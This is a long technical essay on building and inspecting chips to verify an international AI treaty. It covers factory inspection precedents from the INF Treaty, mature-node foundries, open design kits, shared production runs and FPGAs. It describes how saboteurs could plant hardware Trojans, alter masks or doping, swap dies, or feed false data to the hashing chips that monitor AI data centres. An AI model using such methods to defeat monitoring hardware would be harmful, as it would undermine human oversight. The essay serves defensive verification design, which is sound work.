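*The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* is Lifflander's (2015) account of his time as an inspector at the plant. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets refused to let it through the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. The Soviet defence ministry fined the factory for late deliveries, and the factory's managers told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and half-jokingly asked for help paying them.

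On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request, and the missile inside appeared to be an SS-25. They then moved the missile out without a scan, and moved out two more that day after only manual checks. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries then spent five days in Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to measure. By the end of March the machine was scanning missiles. Lifflander says the Americans classified the incident as an "ambiguity" instead of a violation, which presumably made it easier to settle.

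Inspectors were in place about a month after the treaty took effect, but the X-ray machine took nearly 22 months. Before it was in place, officials told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the United States sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complex instruments caused delays. The later START treaty kept American inspectors at Votkinsk but did not use X-rays. Inspectors measured each canister, looked inside it, and recorded a unique number on every missile.

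A chip treaty would need a similar fallback. If the two states could not agree on an imaging machine, they could store the sampled chips under joint seal and examine them later. They would also have to decide whether data centres could use the rest of the batch in the meantime.

### What inspectors could control in a chip factory

The missile inspectors were looking for an object several metres long. A Trojan may consist of a few transistors, and on a 130 nm chip a simple logic gate is a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Inspectors could not tell a bad chip from a good one, either at the factory gate or beside the production line.

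INF is also a weak precedent for letting inspectors inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the monitoring of the missile plants but notes that the inspectors had to stay outside. For AI data centres, it proposes combining in-person inspections with cameras and mechanisms built into the chips. Votkinsk and Magna show that rivals can keep inspectors at each other's factory gates for years and settle a serious dispute, but the inspectors there did not supervise production.

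Inspectors in a chip factory would therefore do better to control the few things that determine what the factory prints. No published plan sets out how to do this for a treaty chip, but ordinary manufacturing practice suggests starting with the masks, wafers, machine settings and scrap.

Inspectors can examine the masks used to print a chip without destroying them. A mature chip needs only a few dozen masks, and each mask's pattern is usually four or five times larger than the one it prints. Each side could use its own machine to compare every mask with the published layout. The two sides would also have to agree on the small corrections that engineers make to the mask's shapes to offset the blurring that light causes in printing.

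The comparison would help detect altered doping, which is nearly impossible to see in a finished chip. A factory normally dopes selected transistors through openings that a mask defines, so a saboteur would usually have to change a mask to alter a particular transistor. The altered opening would be visible on the mask.

After the comparison, the two sides could seal the masks in a vault with two locks, so that neither could open it alone. The INF treaty's inspection rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required inspectors' equipment to be kept in tamper-proof containers in a store with a "dual key" that only both parties together could open. For masks, joint custody would have to continue on the factory floor. Inspectors from both sides would bring a mask to the machine, watch the staff load it and return it to the vault, then compare it with the layout again at the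 end of the run. They would also need to account for every spare mask.

Factories move wafers in lots, typically of 25. At about 1,100 chips per wafer, one lot could yield more than 25,000 network tap chips, perhaps enough for every data centre under a treaty. Inspectors from both sides could follow a single lot through the whole factory. They could record each wafer's number, as the START inspectors did with missiles, and seal the container whenever the lot had to wait. A saboteur would then find it hard to swap in a wafer made elsewhere or take one away for an extra processing step. Guarantee processors for millions of accelerators would need many more lots, so inspectors would have to rely more on cameras and electronic records.

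**Machine settings.** Each machine follows a recipe, a stored list of settings such as temperature, time and the dose of doping atoms. Changing a recipe usually affects the whole wafer, so a saboteur couldn't use it to target a single gate, but could use it to make all the chips wear out early. The two sides could approve a recipe after testing a first batch, record a hash of the file, and check before each lot that the hash still matched. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file, but not that the machine followed it, so both sides should also measure the small test circuits that factories commonly print between the chips.

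**Scrap.** A dishonest employee could declare good wafers faulty and take them away to study or alter. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction. The same rule should cover rejected wafers and old masks. Inspectors could then balance the books for each lot:

wafers started = wafers delivered + wafers examined + wafers destroyed

A team of 30, the INF limit, could staff six posts day and night if each member worked about 34 hours a week. One post might guard the mask vault and another the lithography machines, with the rest at the mask shop, the packaging plant and the test sites.

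Inspectors could also be saboteurs. An inspector left alone with a mask might swap it, so nobody from either side should handle masks or wafers without the other side watching. The INF Treaty let each country reject resident inspectors proposed by the other, and the host country's escorts examined inspection equipment on arrival to confirm that it could do only its treaty task. Both rules would suit a chip factory, though the second would lead to arguments about any complex instrument, as it did with CargoScan.

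### Trade secrets and other customers

A chip company has good reasons to refuse these inspectors. It developed its manufacturing recipes through years of trial and error, and an inspector who stood beside the machines for months could learn a great deal about those recipes. Engineers from a rival country might use that knowledge to improve their own factories.

Baker and colleagues suggest that revealing intellectual property may harm companies less than it first appears, because companies would gain greater confidence in the security of their products and spies have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip technology. The second reason is unlikely to persuade a foundry, which may still have secrets that nobody has stolen. For a simple chip, it would be better to use an old process, whose secrets are worth less. Inspectors could also compare hashes to check that a recipe was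 unchanged, without reading the recipe itself.

INF's rules also offer some protection for secrets. Inspectors needed their own government's permission to disclose what they learned, and they had to avoid interfering with work at the plant. The disclosure rule protects a company from leaks to the press or competitors, but not from the government that sent the inspector. At Magna, the Hercules company operated a private plant under these rules and trained all its employees in security. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the general in charge of the American inspection agency praised Hercules's cooperation "after a difficult start". But the company never had to let Soviet inspectors onto its production floor.

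The foundry's other customers are a harder problem. A foundry makes many companies' chips on the same machines, so locking those machines to one design would stop the rest of its business. Cameras might also record other customers' masks.

Delays would also cost more than the fines at Votkinsk. Some steps must follow each other within hours, and wafers that wait too long can be ruined. The two states would have to agree in advance on points where inspectors could safely halt a batch, or any dispute over a batch might ruin it.

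A dedicated production line would address most of these objections. The company would set aside a room and machines for treaty chips and keep other customers' work out. It could then lock the machines to one design without losing orders, and inspectors could watch everything in the room. If the line used its own recipes, the company could reveal them without exposing those used in its main business.

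The inspectors would still have to supervise repairs, because engineers from the equipment makers would need access to the machines. A line that made only network taps might also finish its work in one or two lots and then stand idle, making each chip expensive. The two states could instead reserve part of an existing plant for a few months, remove other customers' masks and wafers, and make several years' supply in one supervised run. They would have to recheck the machines before any later run, because neither side would have watched them in between.

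Both arrangements are most practical with older equipment. On an advanced node, a reserved line would take capacity from AI accelerators, and its process recipes would be among the company's most valuable secrets.

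## Old manufacturing processes that every party can run

Old equipment is the easiest to supervise jointly, and it has other advantages for a treaty chip. Both rivals and many third countries already run mature nodes such as 180, 130 and 65 nm. Export rules restrict the machines for these nodes less tightly than the machines for advanced chips. The transistors and wires are larger, so an inspector can image them more easily. Each state can also build its own copy of an agreed design at home.

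An old process also makes slower chips that need more space and power. Whether that matters depends on the chip's job.

### Who runs the older plants

About 60% of the world's chip production capacity is at mature nodes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). China's share of the market for 28–65 nm chips rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023. China made 34% of all mature-node chips in 2024 and could make more than 38% by 2030.

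Most plants at 130 nm and above use 200 mm wafers. The industry association SEMI expects these plants to have a worldwide capacity of 7.7 million wafers a month in 2026, according to *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Chinese companies account for 1.7 million of them, or about 22%.

TSMC, by far the largest foundry, and Samsung, only slightly ahead of third-placed SMIC, both prioritize advanced chips. The next eight foundries all run mature nodes. The table gives their revenue for the second quarter of 2026, from TrendForce figures in the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *集邦：今年晶圓代工Q2營收逼近534.9億美元續創新高* (2026).

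| Foundry | Home | Revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | China | 3.0 |
| UMC | Taiwan | 2.2 |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 1.8 |
| Hua Hong | China | 1.3 |
| Tower | Israel | 0.46 |
| Vanguard | Taiwan | 0.45 |
| Nexchip | China | 0.45 |
| PSMC | Taiwan | 0.43 |

SMIC's revenue includes some advanced chips. The table also leaves out the many makers of car and industrial chips that run their own plants.

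Some of this capacity is disappearing or moving to other work. In February 2026 TSMC and Samsung announced that they would shrink or close some of their 200 mm lines, and many of those orders went to Chinese foundries. AI hardware now uses old processes too. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes fast-growing demand for silicon interposers, the wiring layers that connect several chips in one package. A treaty would require few wafers by comparison, but the parties might have to reserve them early.

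### What American and Chinese policy is doing to older chips

China has announced more than $150 billion in state funding for its chip industry and aims to meet 80% of its own demand by 2030. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries filled their mature lines, raised prices and made money in the first half of 2026, largely by selling to Chinese customers. But Wang (2026) reports in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* that one foundry in Guangzhou had persistent losses and sold its chips for less than they cost to make. China's foundries also still lag in lithography and high-end measuring equipment.

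The United States has responded with tariffs. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found that China was unfairly trying to dominate the industry. Its *Notice of Action* (2025) added a new tariff on Chinese chips to an existing 50% tariff. The new tariff is set at 0% until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate not yet announced. Tariffs make Chinese chips more expensive in America, but they don't stop either country from making verification chips for itself.

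The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could do more harm to Chinese plants. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that it would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. In December 2026 Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new machines.

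Existing Chinese plants could keep making 130 nm chips for some time under such a ban, although the loss of servicing would eventually affect any that rely on ASML machines. China is also replacing foreign equipment, and one broker estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The two governments are making it harder to buy each other's older chips, but both have good reason to keep a plant at home that can make them.

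### A warhead detector built on an Apple IIe

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser chose old electronics for a treaty device. Their information barrier for warhead inspections runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor designed in the 1970s.

They give two reasons for trusting such a processor. It is so weak that hiding a function in it would be extremely difficult, and it is implausible that someone planted a flaw more than forty years ago that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet specified.

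The 6502 is also very well understood. It has only 4,237 transistors, made with a process labelled 8 micrometres (8,000 nm). Enthusiasts reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs, and another project built a working replica transistor by transistor.

The prototype uses a standard detector to count gamma rays from an object. It sorts them by energy into 256 channels, merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares the result with a template from a genuine item:

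χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the object under inspection, and Tᵢ is the count in the same bin of the template. A low total means the two match. The host and the inspectors would negotiate the pass mark, which Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set at 100.

They tested the prototype on laboratory sources, using a cobalt-60 source to represent the genuine warhead and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source beside it to represent the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the prototype clearly distinguished the two. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes. The prototype also recorded spectra essentially as good as those from a modern system.

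The test was easy in some respects. It involved no warhead, plutonium or enriched uranium, and Kütt and Glaser apparently made the template by averaging the same 150 genuine measurements, which would make the result look very slightly better than it should. Besides its vintage parts, the prototype has two new circuit cards that they designed, one to power the detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. They published the circuit diagrams, but a rigged converter on the second card could still feed false data to a trustworthy processor.

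Kütt and Glaser claim only that vintage electronics "may" offer a new way to build a device that both sides trust. They planned to use an X-ray microscope to compare the processor with its known circuit, and suggested confirming the age of the parts. Without such checks, a forger could put a new chip in an old package.

Only part of their argument applies to a new verification chip made on an old node. A factory making one today would know its purpose, so the old process would not rule out a planted flaw. The same is true of a newly made 6502, which one company still produces. The argument from simplicity applies only if the new chip's design is small.

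### How much data an old chip can hash

The Apple prototype takes about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray. In that time, a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 2.5 megabytes, so a network tap on such a link needs circuits built for hashing.

SHA3-256 is a more recent standard hash function than SHA-256 and suits hardware well. A typical circuit, or core, takes in 1,088 bits every 24 clock cycles. At 200 MHz, a moderate speed for a 130 nm chip, one core can hash

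1,088 ÷ 24 × 200 million ≈ 9.07 billion bits per second

A 400-gigabit link therefore needs 45 cores (400 ÷ 9.07 ≈ 44.1).

A real chip gives an idea of their size. In *ASIC Implementations of Five SHA-3 Finalists*, Guo, Srivastav and colleagues made and measured a 130 nm chip that included Keccak, the algorithm that became SHA-3. Their Keccak core occupied the area of 42,490 simple gates of 5.76 square micrometres each, or about 0.245 mm². Forty-five such cores would cover 11 mm², less than half of a chip 5 mm square, and would use about 3.6 watts at the measured 8.96 millijoules per gigabit. These are estimates, because Guo's core used slightly smaller blocks of data and the team measured its energy use at only 50 MHz.

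A faster design would need fewer cores. The *Keccak implementation overview* describes a 130 nm core of 48,000 gates that hashes 22.4 Gb/s at 526 MHz, so 18 of them would be enough. But that speed is a design-software estimate made before layout, and wiring usually makes the finished chip slower. At 65 nm, nine cores would be enough if each ran at 48 Gb/s, the speed of a core listed in *A 3D Memristor Architecture for In-Memory Computing Demonstrated with SHA3* (2024).

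The tap also needs circuits that send different groups of packets to different cores, because each core has to process a message in order, and that store the data while it waits. To keep up with a 400 Gb/s link at 200 MHz, the chip must take in 2,000 bits per cycle, which could include three of the shortest Ethernet packets. This complicates the design, but hashing at that rate still looks feasible at 130 nm.

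### Getting fast data onto the chip

The transceiver is probably the harder limit. It has to recover the bits from a rapid series of pulses on the link and pass them to the chip's slower internal circuits. A 400-gigabit link commonly has eight lanes of 50 Gb/s or four of 100 Gb/s.

*OpenSerDes* (Kumar K, Chatterjee and Sen, 2021) presents an all-digital transceiver designed for a 130 nm process. In simulations based on the finished layout, it ran at 2 Gb/s, covered 0.24 mm² and used 219 picojoules per bit. Handling 400 Gb/s would take 200 of these transceivers, which would cover 48 mm² and use about 88 watts. That is more than four times the area and about 24 times the power of the hashing cores.

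Better transceivers are possible at 130 nm. Kumar K and colleagues say that designs with analogue parts run faster, and that much of their own design's power use came from their choice to support very wide inputs. CERN's 130 nm chip for detector data links runs at 4.8 Gb/s, and its 65 nm successor can send at about 10 Gb/s, which is still only about a fifth of the speed of a 50 Gb/s lane.

Adding more slow transceivers does not solve the problem, because something must first read the fast lane and divide its data among them. That requires a newer chip with the kind of complex signal processor that Cankaya considers hard to trust. A newer chip rigged by the prover could pass false data to the hashing chip, which would then compute a correct hash of the false data.

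The parties could avoid the fast chip by requiring the data centre to use slower connections. A 10 Gb/s connection would need only two hashing cores and a transceiver that a 65 nm plant could probably make. That is plenty for text, since a cluster producing ten million four-byte tokens a second would send 0.32 Gb/s. Loading a one-terabyte model through the same connection would take about 13 minutes.

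Slow connections are less suitable for monitoring training. Cankaya says that when accelerators run finished models, taps can surround groups of a few hundred of them, with the heavy traffic kept inside each group. For training, the taps may have to surround the whole cluster, since otherwise they must read the traffic between accelerators, which is far too fast for an old transceiver.

### Jobs that suit an old node

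Signing suits a chip made on an old process. A tap on a 400-gigabit link that makes one 256-bit hash for every megabyte of traffic would produce 50,000 hashes a second, or 12.8 Mb/s. The *Keccak implementation overview* describes a small 130 nm core that can process 39 Mb/s at 200 MHz. That core could combine each second's hashes into one for the chip to sign.

The small core has about 5,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 20,000 transistors, five times as many as the 6502. The signing circuit and the memory would add more, but inspectors might still be able to account for the whole chip. At the same ratio, the 45 fast cores would contain about 7.6 million transistors, but inspectors would only have to understand one core and check that the others matched it.

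A chip made with an old process can also store the signing key and read slow sensors. A sensor that measured a server rack's power use 1,000 times a second, with 16 bits per reading, would produce only 16 kb/s. Sensors on an enclosure or a door would produce less.

With sampled hashing, a fast, untrusted chip could hash all the traffic and commit to the results, and the old chip would then pick records at random and hash them again. The small core could recheck about one ten-thousandth of a 400-gigabit stream. This would expose a fast chip that calculated hashes wrongly, but not one that replaced the data before hashing it, because the old chip would receive the same false records.

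An old node is a poor choice for a tap that must read modern high-speed data lanes directly, and it is unsuitable for a guarantee processor that repeats part of an accelerator's work.

### Why two copies of one design differ

Both states could agree on one description of a small signing chip's logic and each make the chip at home. Kumar K and colleagues explain that this is practical for digital circuits because design software can turn the same description into a layout for each factory's process, whereas engineers have to redraw analogue circuits from scratch. The hashing logic would therefore move easily between plants, but a fast transceiver, and probably the clock and random number source, would need more work at each one.

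The two chips would differ physically. Even at the same node, each plant has its own rules for the width and spacing of wires and its own library of gate layouts, so the software would put the gates in different places and connect them by different routes. The plants would also use different recipes for doping and metal. Even neighbouring chips on one wafer vary slightly at random.

Inspectors would therefore have to compare each chip with its own layout, after both sides had checked that the two layouts carried out the agreed logic. They could not find extra gates by laying an image of the Chinese chip over an image of the American one. Differences in power use or timing between the two chips would not prove tampering either, because untampered chips would also differ.

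The rival states' copies of the chip should still produce hashes that match bit for bit. A state could give both copies the same data, and a mismatch would show that one of them was faulty or rigged. A Trojan triggered only by a rare input would probably pass this test.

Home-made copies would be most useful where each side installs its own chip and the two check each other. Building both from one design makes the results easy to compare, but a mistake in the agreed logic would affect both chips. For this reason, Cankaya wants the two sides' devices to have little design in common. The states could instead agree only on what the chip must do and write the logic separately, but reviewers would then have two designs to check.

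### More factories that could make a false chip

More people can also tamper with chips made on old nodes. Only a few companies can manufacture at the leading edge, but dozens of plants could make an altered 130 nm chip that looked genuine. Someone with access to a shipment could then replace the real chip with the altered one. Larger features also make it easier to study a stolen chip or extract its key.

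This adds little to the danger from the two main rivals, which already have the engineers and plants to alter a mature chip. Controlling their access to masks, wafers and shipments matters more than the age of the process. The added danger comes mainly from other states and from criminals, who might want to steal a model or wreck the agreement.

The larger features of older chips make some Trojans easier to find. At the gate size that Guo and colleagues give, a Trojan of 1,000 extra gates would cover a square about 76 micrometres wide, roughly the width of a human hair. Smaller changes would still be hard to see. The narrowest wires on a 130 nm chip are finer than the wavelength of visible light, so inspectors would need an electron microscope, and even that might not show altered doping.

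American analysts distrust Chinese chips even when the technology is old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory*, a policy memo on older chips, warns that China could build flaws into them and use those flaws to paralyse American society or government in a crisis. It proposes taking apart randomly chosen imported products to find undeclared Chinese chips. That would help to identify a chip's maker but not show whether it contained a Trojan.

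A treaty chip's signing key offers some protection against copies from other factories. A counterfeit could look right and calculate every hash correctly, but it could not sign reports as the genuine chip unless its maker had obtained the key.

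## Open process design kits and shared production runs

Some owners of older plants have published the files that engineers need to design chips for those plants. Outsiders can then check, without the foundry's permission, whether a chip's layout matches its published logic. At several of these plants, customers can also share a production run and get a first batch of chips for a few thousand dollars.

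### What an open kit makes checkable

A process design kit (PDK) is the set of files a foundry gives its customers so they can design chips it can make. It contains design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire, and models that predict how the foundry's transistors behave. It also contains a library of standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates and other small circuits that design software assembles into a layout.

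A kit reveals details of the manufacturing process that a competitor could use. For more than twenty years, foundries kept their kits behind passwords and confidentiality agreements, as Edwards describes in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK*. According to *ZTEE*, an essay by the blockchain research company Flashbots, these agreements also cover any layout drawn with the kit. A chip company can therefore publish its logic but not its layout. Without the layout, inspectors could only compare sample chips with each other, which would miss a Trojan in the masks because it would appear in every sample.

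If the process design kit is public, anyone can run the published logic through the same software with the same settings and check that the result matches the published layout. Inspectors can then compare that layout with images of a finished chip. Commercial design software costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year, but free programs can now perform most of the same tasks.

Two rival governments could also check a chip's layout using a secret process design kit if they ordered their foundries to show the kit to each other's engineers. With a public kit, they wouldn't have to negotiate that access, and other countries and universities could check the layout too. But publishing the layout would defeat any split-fabrication scheme in which the verifier has to keep the wiring secret.

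### Four open kits

Foundries have released at least four open kits, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the files, even in closed commercial products.

| Kit | Foundry | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SkyWater, 130 nm | American company, now a subsidiary of IonQ | ChipFoundry and Cadence offer shared runs |
| GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | US-based company that makes these chips in Singapore | wafer.space offers shared runs |
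| IHP, 130 nm | Publicly funded German research institute | IHP organises its own shared runs |
| ICsprout, 55 nm | Chinese company founded by Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University | Preview, barred from commercial mass production |

Google paid for the 2020 release of SkyWater's process design kit. Google and SkyWater's *SkyWater Open Source PDK* labels the release an experimental preview. Google (2022) announced the GlobalFoundries kit two years later. IonQ, a quantum computing company, bought SkyWater in 2026 for about $1.8 billion, according to Verdict's *IonQ closes $1.8bn SkyWater acquisition after US FTC clearance*. IonQ says SkyWater will keep serving its foundry customers. IonQ can't withdraw the licence for files already published, but the kit would be of little use if the plant stopped running the process.

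ICsprout released its open kit in October 2025 with help from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, partly to protect Chinese designers from foreign policies on open-source chip production. The United States and China therefore each have an open kit for a domestic plant. In principle, each could make its own copy of an agreed chip and rebuild and check the other's layout. The Chinese kit is not ready for this because it has not passed full testing, and ICsprout intends it only for small test batches for the foreseeable future.

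All four kits include ordinary gates and input-output cells, which connect the chip to the outside, but support for on-chip memory is weaker. Flashbots complains that it is poor even compared with closed kits for similar nodes. ICsprout's release lacks a memory generator and a phase-locked loop, the circuit that usually produces a chip's fast clock. Open random number generators and open permanent memory for the signing key are also hard to find.

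### The price of a place on a shuttle

A foundry needs a full mask set whether it prints one wafer or thousands. On a shared production run, called a shuttle, an operator places many customers' designs side by side on one mask set, and each customer pays for a share of the area.

wafer.space, a Singapore company, charged $7,500 for a full slot on its second GlobalFoundries run in 2026. The buyer receives 1,000 dies of about 20 mm² each, or $7.50 per die, and can have them mounted on small circuit boards for another $1.50 each. For its third run, wafer.space announced quarter-size slots from $2,000. The logic area of a quarter slot is 1.73 mm², and the small hashing core suggested for a signing chip would take up less than a tenth of it. The 45 fast cores for a 400-gigabit tap would not fit even in a full slot, because this process packs in only about half as many gates per square millimetre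 as SkyWater's.

Other runs return far fewer chips. IHP has quoted €1,500 per square millimetre for its basic 130 nm process, falling to €1,000 if enough customers join, and supplies 20 bare dies. At the higher price, 20 dies of a chip 5 mm square would cost €37,500, or €1,875 each. The Free Silicon Foundation reported that ICsprout's expected prices in 2025 ranged from $1,400 to $5,600 per square millimetre.

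Chips from a shared production run take several months to arrive. wafer.space planned to deliver the designs for its first run to GlobalFoundries on 5 December 2025 and ship dies on 15 March 2026. *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived* (Ansell, 2026) reports that the wafers spent 12 weeks at the foundry. *Wafers received, sorting robot progress* (Andrew W and Ansell, 2026) announced the first shipments on 19 April, about five weeks late. IHP quotes six to eight months. A government that wanted chips within Cankaya's timeframe of weeks or months would need a finished design before the treaty talks ended.

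### Efabless and its successors

Efabless ran the first open shuttles (shared production runs) on SkyWater's process. In 2021 it charged $9,750 for 100 packaged chips, according to Business Wire. Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear* reports that the company closed abruptly in early 2025, citing "funding challenges".

One of Efabless's customers was Tiny Tapeout, which combines hundreds of very small designs, many by students and hobbyists, on a single chip. Three of its runs were unfinished when Efabless closed (Tiny Tapeout, 2025). The first was waiting for packaging, and 200 of its chips eventually arrived after another company bought them. The second was already in the factory but will probably never be finished. The third never started.

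The designs survived better than the wafers, and within months Tiny Tapeout had moved most of the digital ones to an IHP run. This supports the view that digital logic is easy to move between plants. But the German government had paid for that run, and its terms allowed the chips to go only to the EU and Switzerland, on loan for up to two years. Under such terms, neither American nor Chinese inspectors could have taken a sample home.

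Former Efabless executives Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem restarted SkyWater shuttles through a new company, ChipFoundry. A ChipFoundry run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half the slots; otherwise, the designs wait for the next run, according to Tiny Tapeout. Cadence, which makes design software, offers its own SkyWater shuttle, with submissions for one run open until 16 January 2026, according to Design & Reuse. Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free shuttles, founded wafer.space. Tiny Tapeout had sent 12 chips to three factories by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

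Open kits made this recovery possible because anyone could take over the operator's role. The kits did not help customers whose wafers were stuck in the factory. Governments ordering a treaty chip should therefore contract with the foundry directly and own their wafers from the start.

### Security chips made with open methods

The German HEP project made a hardware security module, a chip that handles secret keys and encryption, mainly for cars. IHP manufactured it at 130 nm. Henkes, Reith and colleagues report in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* that they had working chips in about a year and a half. Memory took up 10.2 mm² of the first version's 11.5 mm², and its designers aimed for a modest clock speed of 25 MHz.

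HEP's processor and most of its design software were open, but the first two versions of the chip used IHP's confidential design kit because no European open kit existed when the project began. The team also needed commercial software to insert test circuits and check the layout. They left out permanent memory and a random number generator because they found no suitable open components. These omissions are serious for a treaty because the chip could not generate an unpredictable key or keep one without power.

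Later work has used IHP's open kit for a larger chip. PULP Platform's *Are open source digital design flows ready for mainstream?* (2024) presents Basilisk, a general-purpose processor with the equivalent of about 1.08 million simple gates. The team completed the 34 mm² design in six months. Basilisk is not a security chip, but a signing chip would be far smaller.

Companies that sell security chips have usually published the logic but kept the layout closed, which lets them use better manufacturing processes. OpenTitan, a Google-led project, designs a chip that checks whether a computer has started with genuine firmware, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the production version. The chip's write-once memory, which can hold keys, combines an open controller with a proprietary memory block, according to Open Se Cura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*. *Open Se Cura*, a related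 research project, has tested selected OpenTitan components at 16 nm, using closed tools where open ones were missing.

The Czech company Tropic Square, which has no factory, designed TROPIC01, a chip that protects keys in devices such as cryptocurrency wallets. The chip entered full production in October 2025, according to Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 The Future-Proof Secure Element Now in Full Production and Available Worldwide* (2025). Its logic and firmware are public, but the company lists these parts as closed: the standard cells, power supplies, random number generator, permanent memories and physically unclonable function (a circuit that derives a secret from manufacturing variation).

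A security team at the wallet maker Ledger used that openness to audit the chip. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) discloses that the team got the chip to run unauthorised firmware in a laboratory. Its secret storage held up well against further attack, according to Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*. Publishing a chip's design helps outsiders find weaknesses in it, like the one the team found, but the audit did not test whether the foundry had built what Tropic Square ordered.

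Baochip, from the hardware designer Andrew Huang, also has largely public logic. TSMC makes it at 22 nm with a closed design kit, and the chip's closed parts include input-output cells and analogue circuits. Earlier, when the company Cramium was planning a 22 nm security chip, Huang wrote on his blog, bunniestudios, that it would be more capable and cost-effective than a 90 nm chip but not "open-to-the-transistors".

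None of these chips yet has everything the parties to a treaty would want: a public layout, open permanent memory, an open random number generator and proven volume production.

### What the foundry and the shuttle operator could still change

An open kit lets outsiders see what the foundry should have printed, but the foundry still receives the complete layout and can print something else. For this reason, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) treat the foundry as untrusted in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, although they knew of no hardware Trojan reported in the wild.

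Even an honest foundry may change the layout. Foundries fill empty areas with small pieces of unconnected metal, called filler, to keep each layer flat. IHP used its own software to add filler to the HEP chip, so the team's layout did not show it. An inspector without the final file could not easily tell harmless filler from an added wire. Henkes and colleagues planned to add the filler with open tools in future, which would include it in the public layout.

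Foundries could also hide back doors in closed blocks. Many chips store keys in eFuses, tiny links that a current burns out permanently. bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) warns that foundries don't let even chip designers see inside their eFuse blocks, so a foundry could build a back door into every one. Huang suspects that someone could detect a later modification to such a block, but that would not help if the back door were part of the original.

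The shuttle operator is one more party to trust. It receives the layout before the foundry does, merges it with other customers' designs and may sort the finished dies, so it could alter the layout or swap dies. Tiny Tapeout's customers depend on the operator even more, because their designs share a chip. One run in November 2025 combined 316 designs, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025). A treaty chip should at least have a die to itself, so that no neighbouring circuit can interfere with it.

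The two states could check the operator by comparing the merged file with their own layout before the file goes to the foundry. Publishing the full file would be harder, because wafer.space lets customers keep their designs secret. The states could also examine an uncut wafer, which wafer.space sold to second-run customers for $2,000. It would show every copy of the chip in its original position, before anyone could swap the dies.

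### From a shuttle to volume production

For a large order, the foundry would make a new mask set containing only the treaty chip. The shuttle operator and other customers would no longer be involved, so the two states could seal the masks and follow the wafers without exposing anyone else's designs. But inspecting the shuttle chips would not verify the new masks. A foundry that expected inspectors to study the first batch closely could make that batch honestly and add a Trojan to the next.

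The design might also change. Engineers could replace an open memory with the foundry's own closed block to save space or reduce the number of faulty chips. Both sides would have to rebuild and check the new layout after each change. They would also need evidence that the chips would last for years in a data centre, which a few working samples cannot provide.

Treaty members that needed only a few thousand simple chips could avoid this step by buying several slots on one shuttle. All the chips would then come from the same masks, and inspectors could sample the batch the data centres would use.

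## Programmable chips configured after fabrication

A foundry that makes a dedicated treaty chip receives the complete layout, so it knows where each circuit sits. Two rival states could keep the foundry from learning this by buying field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), general-purpose chips whose logic is set by a configuration file loaded after they leave the factory. Military networks and stock exchanges already use FPGAs to handle fast data, so the states would not have to commission a new chip.

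### How an FPGA works

Most of an FPGA consists of identical logic cells. Each cell contains a lookup table, a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. A two-input table holding 0, 1, 1, 0 outputs 1 when its inputs differ. If an engineer fills the same table with 0, 0, 0, 1, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Many modern FPGAs have six-input tables, which store 64 bits each (2⁶).

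Programmable switches connect the wires that run between the cells. The configuration memory holds the contents of every table and the setting of every switch. Engineers describe the circuit in the same languages they use for other chips, and the vendor's software turns the description into a configuration file called a bitstream. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off and reload it from a separate memory chip each time they start.

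Other parts have fixed circuits, including the transceivers, the larger memory blocks, the key storage and the configuration engine, which loads the bitstream and decrypts it if needed. These parts are in the same place in every chip of a given model.

### The argument for buying ordinary chips

The case for FPGAs has three steps:

1. The factory does not know what a chip will do or which cells will do it, so a saboteur cannot choose the right cell to alter.
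2. Buyers can pick chips at random from ordinary stock. To be sure of reaching a treaty device, a saboteur would have to alter every chip of that model, and any other customer might notice.
3. Each state can build the configuration itself, from source code that its engineers have read.

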